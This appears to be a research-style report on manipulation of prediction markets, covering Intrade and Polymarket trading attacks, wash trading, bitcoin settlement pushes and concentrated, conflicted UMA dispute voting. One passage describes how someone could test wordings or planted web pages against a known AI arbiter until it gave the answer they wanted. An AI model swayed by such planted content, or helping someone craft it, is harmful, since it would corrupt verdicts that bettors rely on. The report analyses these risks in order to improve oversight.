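*Historical presidential betting markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2004) concluded that betting between 1868 and 1940 forecast presidential elections remarkably well, even though partisans tried to manipulate the odds. But a market can pick the right winner while overstating that candidate's chances, so this record doesn't rule out lasting distortions of a few points.

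### Attacks on online election markets

In the 1999 Berlin state election, the Free Democrats e-mailed members asking them to buy the party's contracts in a political stock market, explaining that many citizens treated the market as an opinion poll. *Manipulation in political stock markets* (Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel, 2004) reports evidence of manipulation in two separate markets on that election.

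Five years later, somebody attacked the price of George W. Bush's re-election on the betting exchange TradeSports. On 15 October 2004, heavy selling drove the price from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Within five minutes of the start of the selling, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. An earlier attack, on 13 September, lowered the price by 13 points in 14 minutes, and the price took about another 45 minutes to recover.

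TradeSports confirmed that a single investor had caused the October fall. Rhode and Strumpf put the investment at about $20,000 and calculate that the seller would have lost more than a tenth of it by immediately buying the contracts back. A commentator accused the seller of trying to help John Kerry, but the trading data didn't identify anyone. If the aim was publicity, the attack worked, because the *Wall Street Journal* covered it and a full-page advertisement there would have cost about $200,000.

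### The Intrade trader who backed Romney

When a sudden sale lowers the price, buyers looking for a bargain can quickly push it back up. In 2012, however, a trader on the betting site Intrade held prices in place for hours by leaving large orders open. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, traced the orders using records that listed every trade and identified each account by number.

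The trader lost nearly $6.9 million betting that Mitt Romney would beat Barack Obama, and supplied about a third of all the money bet on Romney in the final two weeks. On the afternoon of Election Day, there were open orders to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28% to 30% of their $10 payout, and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70% to 71%. Obama's price couldn't rise until traders had bought all the Obama contracts on offer. By 7:30 that evening, this would have cost more than $100,000, and traders couldn't transfer new money to Intrade at short notice.

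Over the next 90 minutes, the trader spent more than $375,000 defending those prices, while Obama's price rose on Betfair, a rival exchange that offered the same bet. When the trader withdrew at about 9 p.m., as the last swing state closed its polls, Intrade's price quickly jumped to Betfair's level. Rothschild and Sethi conclude that the trader distorted Intrade's price modestly for several days and more strongly during the last few hours.

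They consider three motives. The trader may simply have thought Romney was underpriced. Romney contracts were consistently cheaper on Betfair, but Betfair was harder for Americans to use, so buying elsewhere doesn't rule out an honest bet. The trader might also have been insuring a bet that share prices would fall. In 2004, share prices had risen when a Republican victory looked more likely, so backing the Republican could have offset losses from a rise. During the first debate of 2012, however, share prices fell slightly as Obama's chances worsened, so betting on Romney would have been poor insurance against a rise in the wider market.

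The remaining explanation is that the trader was trying to encourage Romney's donors, volunteers and voters, which Rothschild and Sethi find more plausible but cannot prove. The trader's loss was large for a bettor but small next to the $2.6 billion spent on the 2012 presidential race.

### When a large bet is information

In late October 2024, Polymarket's price implied a 67% chance that Donald Trump would win the presidency. Schwartz (2024), in *Election betting site Polymarket gives Trump a 67% chance of winning*, mentions allegations that a single French trader had caused the odds to soar. The *Wall Street Journal* had counted about $30 million in bets on Trump from four linked accounts. Trump's price rose from roughly even to above 60% during the first half of October, though other people were also buying. Unlike the price on TradeSports, it did not reverse quickly and was still high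 at the end of the month.

Polymarket said the trader had extensive experience and was not acting nefariously. The trader told the *Journal* that he wanted to make money and had commissioned polls asking people how they expected their neighbours to vote. If his account is true, his purchases brought private information into the price, which is what a prediction market is meant to reward. But someone trying to make Trump look stronger could have left the same trading record.

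Trump's victory doesn't settle the question, because he was only about 1.3 times as likely to win with a true chance of 67% as with one of 50%. The trader's betting on only one side also proves little, since Rothschild and Sethi found that 87% of traders in Intrade's 2012 market never changed sides.

How long a price change lasts also doesn't reliably show whether a trader manipulated the market. A quick reversal suggests that the bet reflected no new information, but other traders may have wrongly dismissed a well-informed buyer. If the price stays high, the buyer may have been right or may have misled everyone else. Without a control group, trading records can't distinguish between these explanations. A rival exchange offers a rough comparison, but its customers may differ and the same trader may bet on both.

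Random bets provide a better comparison. One of the researchers behind the New York study placed 11 rounds of bets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university exchange, during the 2000 presidential campaign. The researcher used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones share index to choose which candidate to back, so the bets had nothing to do with political news. They totalled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in the presidential markets.

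Iowa ran one market on who would win the most votes and another on each candidate's share of the vote. Some bets went into only one of them, which left the other as a control. On average, the bets raised prices by about 4% within half an hour. Half the effect disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve. Prices in the control market barely moved, which suggests traders did not mistake the bets for news.

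Rasooly and Rozzi's random bets on Manifold, by contrast, still affected prices after two months. A presidential race has frequent polls and many observers, whereas Manifold's questions often had neither. A quick price recovery in a famous election is therefore weak evidence that prices would recover quickly in a market on an obscure factual claim. No researcher has randomly placed a bet as large as those of 2012 or 2024, so the effects of those bets are less certain.

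### Fake trading volume

A trader can also make a market look busier than it is through wash trading, which means buying and selling among accounts she controls, or with partners, without really changing her position. It is the trading equivalent of a Sybil attack. Someone who passes 10,000 contracts between two accounts 100 times adds a million contracts to the recorded volume and ends up holding what she started with.

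Fake trades can mislead people without moving the price, because people often treat heavy trading as a sign that a price reflects many opinions. They can also draw attention to a chosen question, because Polymarket's home page ranks markets by trading volume over the previous 24 hours.

Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, looked for groups of accounts that traded mostly among themselves. They scored each account by how often it closed its positions, then repeatedly adjusted that score towards its trading partners' scores. An honest professional trader may close positions just as often, but usually trades with many people who don't. The method marked a trade as probable wash trading when both accounts had high scores.

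It marked nearly 25% of all Polymarket volume from November 2022 to October 2025, and 14% of the 1.26 million accounts that had ever traded. The marked share of volume peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell to less than 5% in May 2025 and was about 20% in early October. By market type, the share was 45% in sports, 17% in elections and 3% in cryptocurrency. Yash Kanoria, a co-author, told Fortune (2025) that such trading adds neither liquidity nor information.

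These are estimates, because there is no list of confirmed wash trades to check them against. But money transfers and shared display names linked some of the suspicious accounts, including groups of tens of thousands. Schwartz reports that Chaos Labs, a blockchain research firm, used a different method and attributed about a third of trading in the 2024 presidential market to wash trading.

At the time of the study, Polymarket charged no trading fees and did not verify users' identities, which made fake trades cheap. Many users also expected Polymarket to issue a token and reward past trading with free tokens. Polymarket has since introduced fees on some markets, so the estimate may not apply to current trading.

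### Moving bitcoin's price just before settlement

Some traders can change the fact they are betting on. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that paid $1 if bitcoin ended a five-minute window at or above its starting price. Chainlink, a data service, supplied both prices by combining figures from many exchanges.

Suppose bitcoin starts at $100,000 and is at $99,995 with ten seconds left. A trader who holds "up" contracts could buy enough bitcoin to lift the price above $100,000, and Chainlink would still report the price correctly. If the price falls back afterwards, she may lose a little on the bitcoin but collect much more on the contracts.

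*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), by Dai, Jia and Yu of Stanford and Singapore Management University, looks for signs of this in more than 60 million Polymarket trade records and in bitcoin trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. It compares July to October 2025, before Polymarket offered any of these short contracts, with the eight weeks after their launch.

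After the launch, one-sided buying or selling on Binance rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window, relative to the rest of the window. The increase was about 3.9 times as large when the contract was still near even odds and a small push could decide it. A price change caused by real news would usually last, but in the ten seconds after the window, Bitcoin's price reversed by about a quarter of the final movement in these close cases and a tenth in the others.

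The researchers then selected the 10% of windows with the most unusual bursts of trading at the end. The table shows how often the less likely side won when late trading favoured it. It also includes results from after August 2026, when Polymarket changed its settlement rule.

| Chance the market gave the favourite | Underdog won, ordinary windows, February–April | Underdog won, late push in its favour, February–April | Underdog won, ordinary windows, August–October | Underdog won, late push in its favour, August–October |
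|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 24% |
| 60–70% | 29% | 68% | 33% | 16% |
| 70–80% | 18% | 54% | 24% | 23% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 54% | 13% | 12% |
| 90–100% | 1% | 34% | 2% | 3% |

Some of these late bursts could have been responses to news or hedging by Polymarket traders. Dai and colleagues argue against hedging because a nearly decided contract leaves little risk to hedge, yet the pushes often reversed the likely outcome of such contracts. Hedgers would also have bought bitcoin gradually as their risk grew, instead of waiting for the last ten seconds.

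The researchers identify 821 probable manipulators, who gained $8.2 million in the selected windows over about two months, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. These sums are less certain than the price pattern. The researchers counted an account as a manipulator if it traded in at least five of those windows and made at least $2,000 in them overall, so the group may include lucky traders. Since one trader's gain is another's loss, removing the biggest winners also guarantees that the remaining traders show a loss as a group.

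Dai and colleagues propose longer windows, which give the price more time to move away from its starting level, so a late push is less likely to change the outcome. Data from Polymarket's 15-minute contracts, which settled by the same rule, support this. Late one-sided trading rose by only about 7%, with no detectable price reversal.

Another remedy is to settle on an average price. If a trader raises bitcoin's price by $60 for the last ten seconds of a minute, she raises that minute's average by only $10. Polymarket began using 30-second averages for the five-minute contracts on 7 August 2026 and moved to 60 seconds a week later. It announced the change a month after the first version of the study appeared, though the timing alone doesn't show that the study prompted it.

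Late pushes then stopped helping the underdog, as the table shows. Averaging would also have stopped late news from reversing a contract, so the change in trading is stronger evidence of manipulation than the change in outcomes. Before the switch, late one-sided trading increased about 3.3 times as much in close contracts as in others, but this difference disappeared afterwards. The 921 accounts that met the profit test in the 79 days before the switch had made $7.4 million in suspicious windows, but only $8,000 in the 79 days after the new rule took full effect. Dai and colleagues found little sign that traders had spread their pushes over the full minute instead.

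### Faked evidence and pressure on sources

Traders can sometimes recognise false evidence. In October 2024, Polymarket users traded $44 million of contracts on whom an HBO documentary would identify as Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's anonymous inventor. Rahman and colleagues list four fakes that circulated before the broadcast, including a supposedly leaked e-mail and invented closing credits. None moved prices materially, while several genuine reports did. But these fakes could only mislead traders, not change how the bet was settled, because that depended on the film.

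Tampering is more dangerous when it alters the source used to settle a bet. In November 2025, someone edited the Institute for the Study of War's online map to show a Russian advance in the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, shortly before a Polymarket bet that relied on the map was due to settle. The institute, an American research group, confirmed that the edit was unauthorised and removed it. The timing gives bettors an obvious motive, but the institute did not say in its statement who made the edit or link it to a bet.

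Bettors may also pressure the person who writes the record. In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground near Beit Shemesh. Polymarket users had bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and an intercepted missile would not count. Fabian said that people with money at stake asked him to describe the impact as falling debris from an interception, and that some threatened to kill him when he refused. The link to betting is clearer than in the map case because the messages were about the bet. Fabian did not change his report, so the attempt to corrupt the evidence failed.

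## Voting records: who decides disputed bets

UMA's voters reveal their choices on the second day of a vote, and a public blockchain records each choice and the number of tokens behind it. Polymarket's trades are also public. Journalists and researchers have combined the two records to find out how many people decide disputed bets and whether any of them had bet on the outcome.

### How often bets reach a vote

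Nechepurenko's records contain about one dispute for every hundred proposals. A Polymarket spokeswoman told journalists that only 0.2% of contracts trigger UMA votes, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. Both figures can be right, because the first dispute leads only to a replacement request, and a binding vote follows only if that request is disputed too. Nechepurenko counted 253 disputes over replacement requests, or 0.16% of all proposals, which is close to Polymarket's figure.

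In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) counted disputed markets using Polymarket's own data feed and found a rate between the other two.

| What the count includes | Number | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All disputes, to November 2025 | 1,604 | 159,447 proposals | 1.0% |
| Disputes over a replacement request, to November 2025 | 253 | 159,447 proposals | 0.16% |
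| Markets with at least one dispute, to October 2025 | 558 | 140,582 markets | 0.40% |
| Contracts that trigger a UMA vote (Polymarket, 2026) | – | – | 0.2% |

The third row counts a market once even if people dispute it twice, but that explains only part of the difference from the first row. Nechepurenko's figures imply disputes over roughly 1,350 separate questions, so Polymarket's feed probably leaves out many of them.

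Dispute rates also fall when the total includes bets that could never have reached UMA. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) gives a total of 435,672 markets settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. A count of every settled market includes bets on short-term price movements, which settle automatically, so a dispute rate based on it would be a poor guide to the risk of a dispute over a political bet with loosely worded rules.

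By mid-May 2026, more than 1,150 Polymarket bets had led to disputes that year, Osipovich and Kessler (2026) reported in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* for the *Wall Street Journal*. That was already more than in all of 2025, according to figures from the trading service Betmoar cited in ReadOn's *Strange Judges*. But Polymarket was also growing quickly, so the average bet may not have become more likely to end in a dispute. ReadOn puts Polymarket's trading in the first quarter of 2026 at $26.2 billion, up 90% on the previous quarter.

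Bloomberg examined nearly 2,000 contracts that traders had disputed over a year. According to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*, about 230 of those disputes came in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, and the April contracts had more than $1 billion in trading. Some reposts wrongly give the April total as $10 billion. Wen and colleagues put trading in all the disputed markets they found up to October 2025 at $972 million, about as much as in April 2026 alone.

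These sums overstate what an attacker could win. If a contract changes hands ten times, all ten trades count towards the volume, but the contract pays out only once. Wash trading inflates the volume further. Open interest would be a better measure, though it is harder to reconstruct for past dates.

An attacker would look for a market with too little stake behind it, like the 24 that Liu and colleagues found, so Polymarket's 0.2% figure is reassuring only about a bet chosen at random.

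### How few wallets hold the votes

In October 2025, Rahman and colleagues reported that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and thirteen controlled more than 65%. Two news organisations found similar concentration when they examined votes on Polymarket disputes in May 2026. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* quotes Bloomberg's calculation that nine wallets accounted for roughly half of all the tokens voted. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports the *Journal*'s finding that the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes.

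Bloomberg's article, excerpted by the news aggregator FeedBagel, says the nine wallets "effectively gained control" of the most contested bets. Under UMA's 65% threshold, they have only partial control. If the nine cast half the votes, they can block any answer by voting together, because everyone else holds at most half the stake. To impose an answer, they would need other holders with at least another 15% of the stake to join them.

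Rahman and colleagues report that thirteen wallets hold more than 65% of the stake, enough to settle any bet by themselves. Plutocratic capture is therefore possible, since these holders could force a false verdict if they agreed to, but the figure doesn't show that they have ever done so. Large holders who vote alike may be colluding, or they may all have read the same rules and reached the obvious conclusion.

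The number of wallets can overstate how many people control a vote, because one person can own several. It can also understate how many people own the tokens, because one wallet can vote on behalf of many holders. UMA.rocks, a startup, lets holders pool their tokens and leaves the voting to a committee. ReadOn reports that it accounts for about 8% of the votes in recent disputes. The tokens may belong to hundreds of people, but an attacker would only have to win over the committee.

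### Voters with bets of their own

UMA does not stop token holders from voting on bets in which they have money, as Osipovich and Kessler point out. Most voters are also anonymous, so people on the other side of a bet usually can't tell who is deciding it.

The *Journal* linked at least 60% of active UMA voters directly to Polymarket accounts. An account alone is not a conflict of interest, because the voter may have no position in the disputed market. But in roughly one in five disputes (more than 300, according to ReadOn), at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer.

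Barron's (2026) found conflicts much more often. It randomly sampled 50 Polymarket bets that UMA votes had settled over a recent four-month period. In 36 of them (72%), at least one voter had an active bet on the market, and every voter with a bet voted for the side they had bet on. Barron's used an AI coding tool to search the blockchain data. It disclosed that its publisher, Dow Jones, has a data partnership with Polymarket.

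Chance can't explain the difference between 20% and 72%, because the margin of error on the 72% figure, which is based on 50 cases, runs from about 58% to 83%. The two newspapers covered different periods and may have linked wallets differently. Barron's also sampled only bets settled by a vote, and these may attract more voters with a stake in the outcome than disputes that end with an uncontested second answer. Both figures could be too low, because they would miss voters who bet from unlinked wallets.

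Honest voters could have produced the perfect match between bets and votes in Barron's sample, even though it looks damning. Someone who reads the rules and concludes that the answer is "no" has reason to both buy "no" and vote "no". The bet and the vote would then agree because they come from the same belief.

How surprising the match is depends on how often honest traders change their minds. Suppose that 90% of the time, an honest voter's bet is on the side she favours when she votes. With one such voter in each of the 36 cases, the chance that every vote would match the voter's bet is 0.9³⁶, or about 2%. But a trader who changes her mind can sell her contracts before she votes. If such sales raise the 90% to 98%, the chance of a perfect match rises to about 48%.

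The size of a voter's stake also matters. A small holder who lies to protect her bet will almost never change the verdict, but a holder with 10% of the total stake is more likely to. A count of disputes in which at least one voter had a bet on the outcome doesn't distinguish between the two, and it would rise if many small holders placed tiny bets out of curiosity.

A better test would recount each vote without the voters who had bet on the outcome. Suppose holders have staked 20 million tokens and 14 million of them, or 70%, back "yes". If people with bets on "yes" own 3 million of those 14 million, removing them leaves 11 million out of 17 million, or 64.7%, so "yes" would narrowly fail. The recount would not change the result of a lopsided vote. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports one in which 98.6% of the voting power backed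 "no". Even if half of all the votes had come from people with bets on "no", about 97% of the remaining votes would still have backed "no".

A recount can't clear a verdict completely, because people with no bet may have voted with the large traders to be on the winning side. The timing of bets would give another clue. A bet that a voter placed before anyone knew the outcome is more worrying than one she placed after reading the evidence, since she may have learned that her early bet was wrong and voted to avoid losing it.

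Voters can also profit from a dispute without making the verdict false. A committee member who knows how 8% of the votes will go could buy the likely winner before other traders find out. The people who sold to her would lose money even though the bet settled correctly.

### How UMA, Polymarket and a voter responded

Polymarket's website describes UMA's token holders as "an impartial arbiter", according to Barron's, which is hard to reconcile with the newspaper's findings. The company's spokeswoman responded to criticism by saying that the system "distributes resolution authority across a transparent, marketwide framework". The newspapers could analyze the votes only because they are transparent, but power concentrated in nine or ten wallets is not widely distributed. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, was less defensive at Harvard Business School in March 2026, where he called the process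 "messy" and promised improvements.

UMA told Barron's that economic incentives secure its dispute process. But the penalty for backing a losing answer is small compared with many bets, and a false verdict would lower the token's price only if traders recognised it as false.

The most direct defence came from "Scout", a member of the UMA.rocks committee until the startup removed him over allegations of manipulation. He denied wrongdoing but acknowledged that he regularly voted on disputes in which he had bets. Chepkova reports that he told the *Journal* that the alternative to "traders with a conflict of interest" was "morons with no conflict of interest". He argued that voters with nothing at stake spend "five minutes max" on research.

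Scout is right that money can encourage effort. In experiments by Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, people judged headlines more accurately when they were paid for correct answers, and a trader with thousands of dollars at risk may know every clause of the rules. But a bet rewards research only until the trader places it. Afterwards, she earns money if her side wins, whether or not it is right, and she can use the knowledge that would help her judge the dispute well to argue persuasively for a false answer.

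Traders could keep presenting their evidence on Discord but leave the voting to people who earn a fee for checking it, rather than to amateurs. Liu and colleagues' simulation suggests that such fees would be affordable.

### Measuring whether verdicts are true

Concentration and conflicts show that false verdicts are possible, but not how common they are. The simplest available measure of accuracy is Nechepurenko's comparison of first proposals with final settlements on Polymarket's newest contracts. Between September and November 2025, 99.8% to 99.9% of them matched. Nechepurenko warns against reading this as an accuracy rate. A false proposal that nobody challenges becomes the settlement and counts as a match.

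An independent audit would avoid this circularity. Researchers could draw a random sample of settled bets, including undisputed ones, and give the rules and evidence to readers with no money at stake. The readers should not see the verdict or the market price. They could then classify each settlement as correct, incorrect or premature, or decide that the rules allow more than one answer. If readers checked 300 bets and found no errors, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%. Binding votes are rare enough that the readers could check every one from a given year.

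The undisputed bets matter because disputes are not a random sample of errors. People pay to challenge an answer when they have noticed it and have enough money at stake, so a false answer in a small market may be accepted without anyone checking it.

Old evidence is hard to audit because websites change and news outlets correct their reports. Nechepurenko could not establish when the named source published its answer for any of the 185,550 questions in the data, so an auditor would often struggle to tell whether a proposal came too early. An audit also can't detect whether someone tampered with the evidence before the vote, unless the source later admits it.

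A cheaper method is to get a second opinion from language models. Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 disputed markets that had since settled, and told them to apply Polymarket's rules and search only for information from before the decision. Each model answered three times, and the researchers used its majority answer.

| Model | Agreed with the final result, out of 259 | Gave the same answer all three times |
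|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 232 (90%) | 88% |
| Qwen Max | 231 (89%) | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 228 (88%) | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 203 (78%) | 64% |
| GPT-4o with search | 185 (71%) | 86% |

The model in the last row usually gave the same answer each time, but it differed from the final result in 74 markets, more than any other model.

Wen and colleagues treat the final result as the right answer, so a model that correctly rejected a false verdict would be marked wrong. DeepSeek disagreed with the result in 27 markets. Those would be the natural place to look for mistakes by UMA, but the study doesn't examine them individually or check whether the models disagreed with the result in the same markets. It also doesn't give the proportion of "no" results. If 70% of the markets had settled as "no", a program that always answered "no" would have done about as well as the weakest model.

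Calling these results UMA verdicts is also a problem because Wen and colleagues selected any disputed market that later settled. Their example of a typical history is a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and then settlement. In such a market nobody challenged the second proposal, so token holders cast no binding vote. The agreement rates may therefore show how often the models matched an ordinary proposer, and can't be used to measure how well large token holders judge.

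Web searches may also have helped the models. Telling a model to ignore later information doesn't stop a search engine from returning it, and news written before the decision could have reported which outcome the market favored. However, these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

### Limiting who may propose

UMA's main reform so far is the whitelist of approved proposers it introduced on Polymarket in August 2025, which affects the step before a vote. The list began with 37 addresses, according to Catenaa's *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes* (2025). Other users can ask someone on the list to propose an answer. Anyone may still dispute an answer, and token holders vote as before, though some reports wrongly described the whitelist as a limit on who may vote.

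The change mostly addressed carelessness. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* explains that inexperienced proposers often submitted answers too early, which delayed markets by up to four days. UMA reported fewer disputes after enforcement began, and Nechepurenko's data are consistent with this. People disputed 144 of 55,132 proposals (0.26%) on the contracts that can use the whitelist, compared with 1.4% on all the older contracts.

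That comparison doesn't isolate the whitelist's effect, because the older contracts cover several years and a different mix of questions, and Nechepurenko could not confirm from the blockchain whether the whitelist applied to each request. Disputes also rose in 2026, so the whitelist did not eliminate the problem, though there might have been even more disputes without it.

Fewer careless proposals mean fewer needless votes, but the whitelist doesn't make the remaining votes harder to buy. It also leaves a small group to propose the first answer. One address made 66% of the proposals on the new contracts in September 2025 and 45% in November, when the top five addresses made 71%. This is less dangerous than the concentration of votes, because anyone can challenge a proposal. Disputes were also spread more widely than proposals, with 39 addresses making the 64 disputes in November.

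### Barring voters who have bets

To limit conflicts of interest, Polymarket tightened its integrity rules in 2026 and now bars users from markets where they could directly influence the event, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Publishes Enhanced Market Integrity Rules for US, DeFi Platforms*. Read literally, the rule would stop a minister from betting on her own resignation. It would not cover a UMA voter, who influences how the bet is settled but not the event itself.

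UMA could refuse to count votes from any wallet linked to a bet on the same question, but voters could evade the rule by betting from another wallet, as in a Sybil attack. Only honest traders would lose their votes, and fewer conflicts would appear in the public record. The newspapers found so many conflicts partly because voters had little reason to hide them.

A ban would also reduce the number of voters. If many of the 60% of voters with Polymarket accounts could not vote in a popular market, the remaining large holders would have an even bigger share of the vote. UMA would also need to change its threshold, because an answer must win 65% of all staked tokens, including tokens not used to vote.

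Asking voters to declare their bets would be easier to introduce, and a delegate such as UMA.rocks could make it a condition of committee membership. A false declaration would at least give the committee grounds to remove a member. Reform of UMA itself looked less likely in May 2026, when Risk Labs had paused its promised governance changes, according to CryptoRank's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds*, a summary of Bloomberg's article.

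### Letting the exchange decide

Kalshi settles its own bets, and nobody can gain votes on its review committee by buying tokens. Customers know who made the decision, and a regulator can question it. Nic Carter, a partner at the investment firm Castle Island Ventures, told the *Journal* that Polymarket should take the same responsibility instead of leaving disputes to anonymous token holders.

Polymarket had a legal reason to outsource disputes. It began using UMA in 2022, the year it settled with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator, over unregistered contracts. Chepkova explains that outside judges strengthened Polymarket's argument that it was a decentralised offshore system beyond the regulator's reach. That argument has weakened since Polymarket bought a licensed American exchange and returned to the US market in late 2025, but its terms of use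 still disclaim responsibility for disputes.

Having the operator decide disputes shifts the risk of corruption but doesn't remove it. An attacker would have to bribe or threaten a few employees, and the company itself might favour its largest customers or avoid a verdict that would embarrass it. Outsiders can't check for this as they can with UMA, because Kalshi doesn't publish a record of who voted for what. Kota adds that Kalshi's method depends on trust in a single company and would be hard to extend to thousands of markets at once. No comparison of the two systems on the same questions shows which makes fewer mistakes.

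Polymarket already has some powers of this kind. In Nechepurenko's data, which cover 185,550 questions up to November 2025, administrators paused or flagged a question, or reversed such a step, 17 times and took ten other administrative actions. Open intervention was rare, though the data don't include the reasons for these actions.

### Letting AI decide

Kota tested AI arbiters on 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled. Three models, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, received the same search results and answered independently. A vote weighted by their confidence was right 83.4% of the time, only one percentage point better than the best single model. Always answering "no" would have been right 59% of the time. Combining the models helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes, as human voters do when they copy one another.

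Kota also gave each model the others' reasoning and let it revise its answer. Accuracy fell to about 76%, lower than any model achieved alone, because some models replaced correct answers with wrong ones that other models had stated confidently. This is some reason for caution about the debates that UMA's voters hold on Discord, although people may argue differently from models.

All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. If an exchange settled those questions automatically and sent the rest to people, it would make about 12 mistakes in 560 automatic settlements. That is too many for a market worth millions, but a challenge period could catch some of them.

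People would be left to decide the questions that attackers prefer. In Kota's test, accuracy was above 92% on sports and financial questions but below 67% on questions about cryptocurrency and companies. Most of the questions were also ordinary and uncontested. The test treated Kalshi's rulings as the right answers, so it measured agreement with Kalshi, just as Wen and colleagues measured agreement with Polymarket.

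An AI arbiter would hold no tokens or bets, so it would remove the conflicts of interest that the newspapers found. But someone who knew which model would judge a bet could privately test different wordings or planted web pages on it, and bet only after finding one that worked. This kind of testing is harder to do with a human crowd. Somebody must also choose the model, write its instructions and decide when to overrule it, and that person would have much of the power that Kalshi's committee has now.

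AI might also help by finding badly written questions before trading starts. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 549 markets that traders later disputed and 549 that they didn't. The best model told them apart 57% of the time, and two did worse than the 50% expected by chance. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from messy events and conflicting reports rather than wording. The models of the time may also have been poor at spotting loopholes.

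### Changes by December 2026

Criticism of UMA reached the courts in July 2026, when a lawsuit alleged that Polymarket's method of establishing the truth was open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*). The allegation is not evidence that any bet was decided wrongly, but a court could order the disclosure of identities and messages that blockchain records don't contain.

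*Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026) reports that Polymarket was meanwhile testing a new version of its system that can take answers from UMA, the data service Chainlink or other sources, depending on the market. The article is AI-generated and no person reviewed it, so the details need confirmation. The new version could settle more bets with clear numerical answers without involving token holders, but bets that depend on the meaning of a word would still need a judge.

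Votes were still used to settle disputed bets at the end of the year. In early December, a market on the wallets of bitcoin's inventor went to final review after traders challenged two proposals to settle it as "yes", according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*.

A larger change may come from a token that Polymarket plans to issue. The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure, launches USDC-backed Polymarket USD token* reports that the planned token could take over dispute resolution from UMA. Its holders might have more to lose from a false verdict, because the token's value would depend directly on Polymarket's reputation. But if Polymarket gives tokens to its most active traders, as many users have expected, the voters will be the people most likely to have bets on the answer. Traders who faked their volume to earn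 tokens would also receive votes.

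## Case reports: disputed Polymarket verdicts

Voting records show who had the power to decide a disputed bet, but judging whether they decided correctly also requires the exact rule and the evidence voters had at the time. Five bitterly disputed Polymarket bets have enough of a public record to attempt this, though some records are much fuller than others.

| Question | Month of verdict | Total trading | Verdict |
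|---|---|---|---|
| Will the US and Ukraine agree to a minerals deal by 31 March 2025? | March 2025 | About $7 million | Yes |
| Will Volodymyr Zelenskyy wear a suit before July 2025? | July 2025 | $237 million | No |
| Will the Trump administration declassify UFO files in 2025? | December 2025 | $16 million | Yes |
| Will the company Strategy sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026? | June 2026 | More than $60 million | No |
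| Will the US and Iran agree to a permanent peace deal, and when? | June 2026 | $345 million when the dispute began | Yes |

### The Ukraine minerals deal

Early in 2025 the United States was negotiating for access to Ukraine's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Polymarket's contract paid out on "yes" if the two countries agreed to any deal explicitly involving these metals between 2 February and 31 March. Struct's *Ukraine agrees to give Trump rare earth metals before April*, a page of trading data, gives the full rule. An announcement of a deal was enough, even if the deal never took effect, and the outcome had to be based on official information from the two governments.

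In late March, while talks were still going on and nobody had signed anything, someone proposed settling the bet as "yes". According to DL News' *Suspicious Polymarket activity triggers furore*, a person with direct knowledge of the matter said the proposer deliberately chose a weekend, when fewer people were paying attention. Another trader disputed the proposal. Posts urging a "yes" vote then allegedly filled the Discord thread where UMA's voters look for evidence, and the vote came out "yes". The bet had settled by 26 March, five days before the contract was due to end.

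The right answer was almost certainly "too early", because a deal was still possible, so "no" would have been premature too. Liu and colleagues also conclude from the public evidence that the market was not yet ready to settle. Polymarket agreed, and had clarified that the two countries had not reached a mutual agreement.

Polymarket refused to refund the losers. In a Discord statement quoted in Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, it acknowledged that the market had "resolved against the expectations of our users and our clarification" but added that "this wasn't a market failure". The team member who wrote the statement called the situation unprecedented and described a day in "war rooms" with UMA to make sure it would not happen again. *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet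 Resolves* reports that Polymarket also asked users for suggestions and promised clearer rules. The refusal makes sense only if a market counts as working whenever it follows its procedure, even when the company running it thinks the answer is wrong.

Many traders blamed a single large holder. ForkLog repeats an allegation by Wu Blockchain, a cryptocurrency news account, that a "UMA tycoon" cast 5 million tokens, or 25% of the votes, through three accounts. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* instead accuses the owner of one wallet, BornTooLate.eth, which held about 1.3 million tokens and voted "yes". By Wu Blockchain's figures, that would be about 6.5% of the votes. Neither report says whether the wallet was one of the three accounts.

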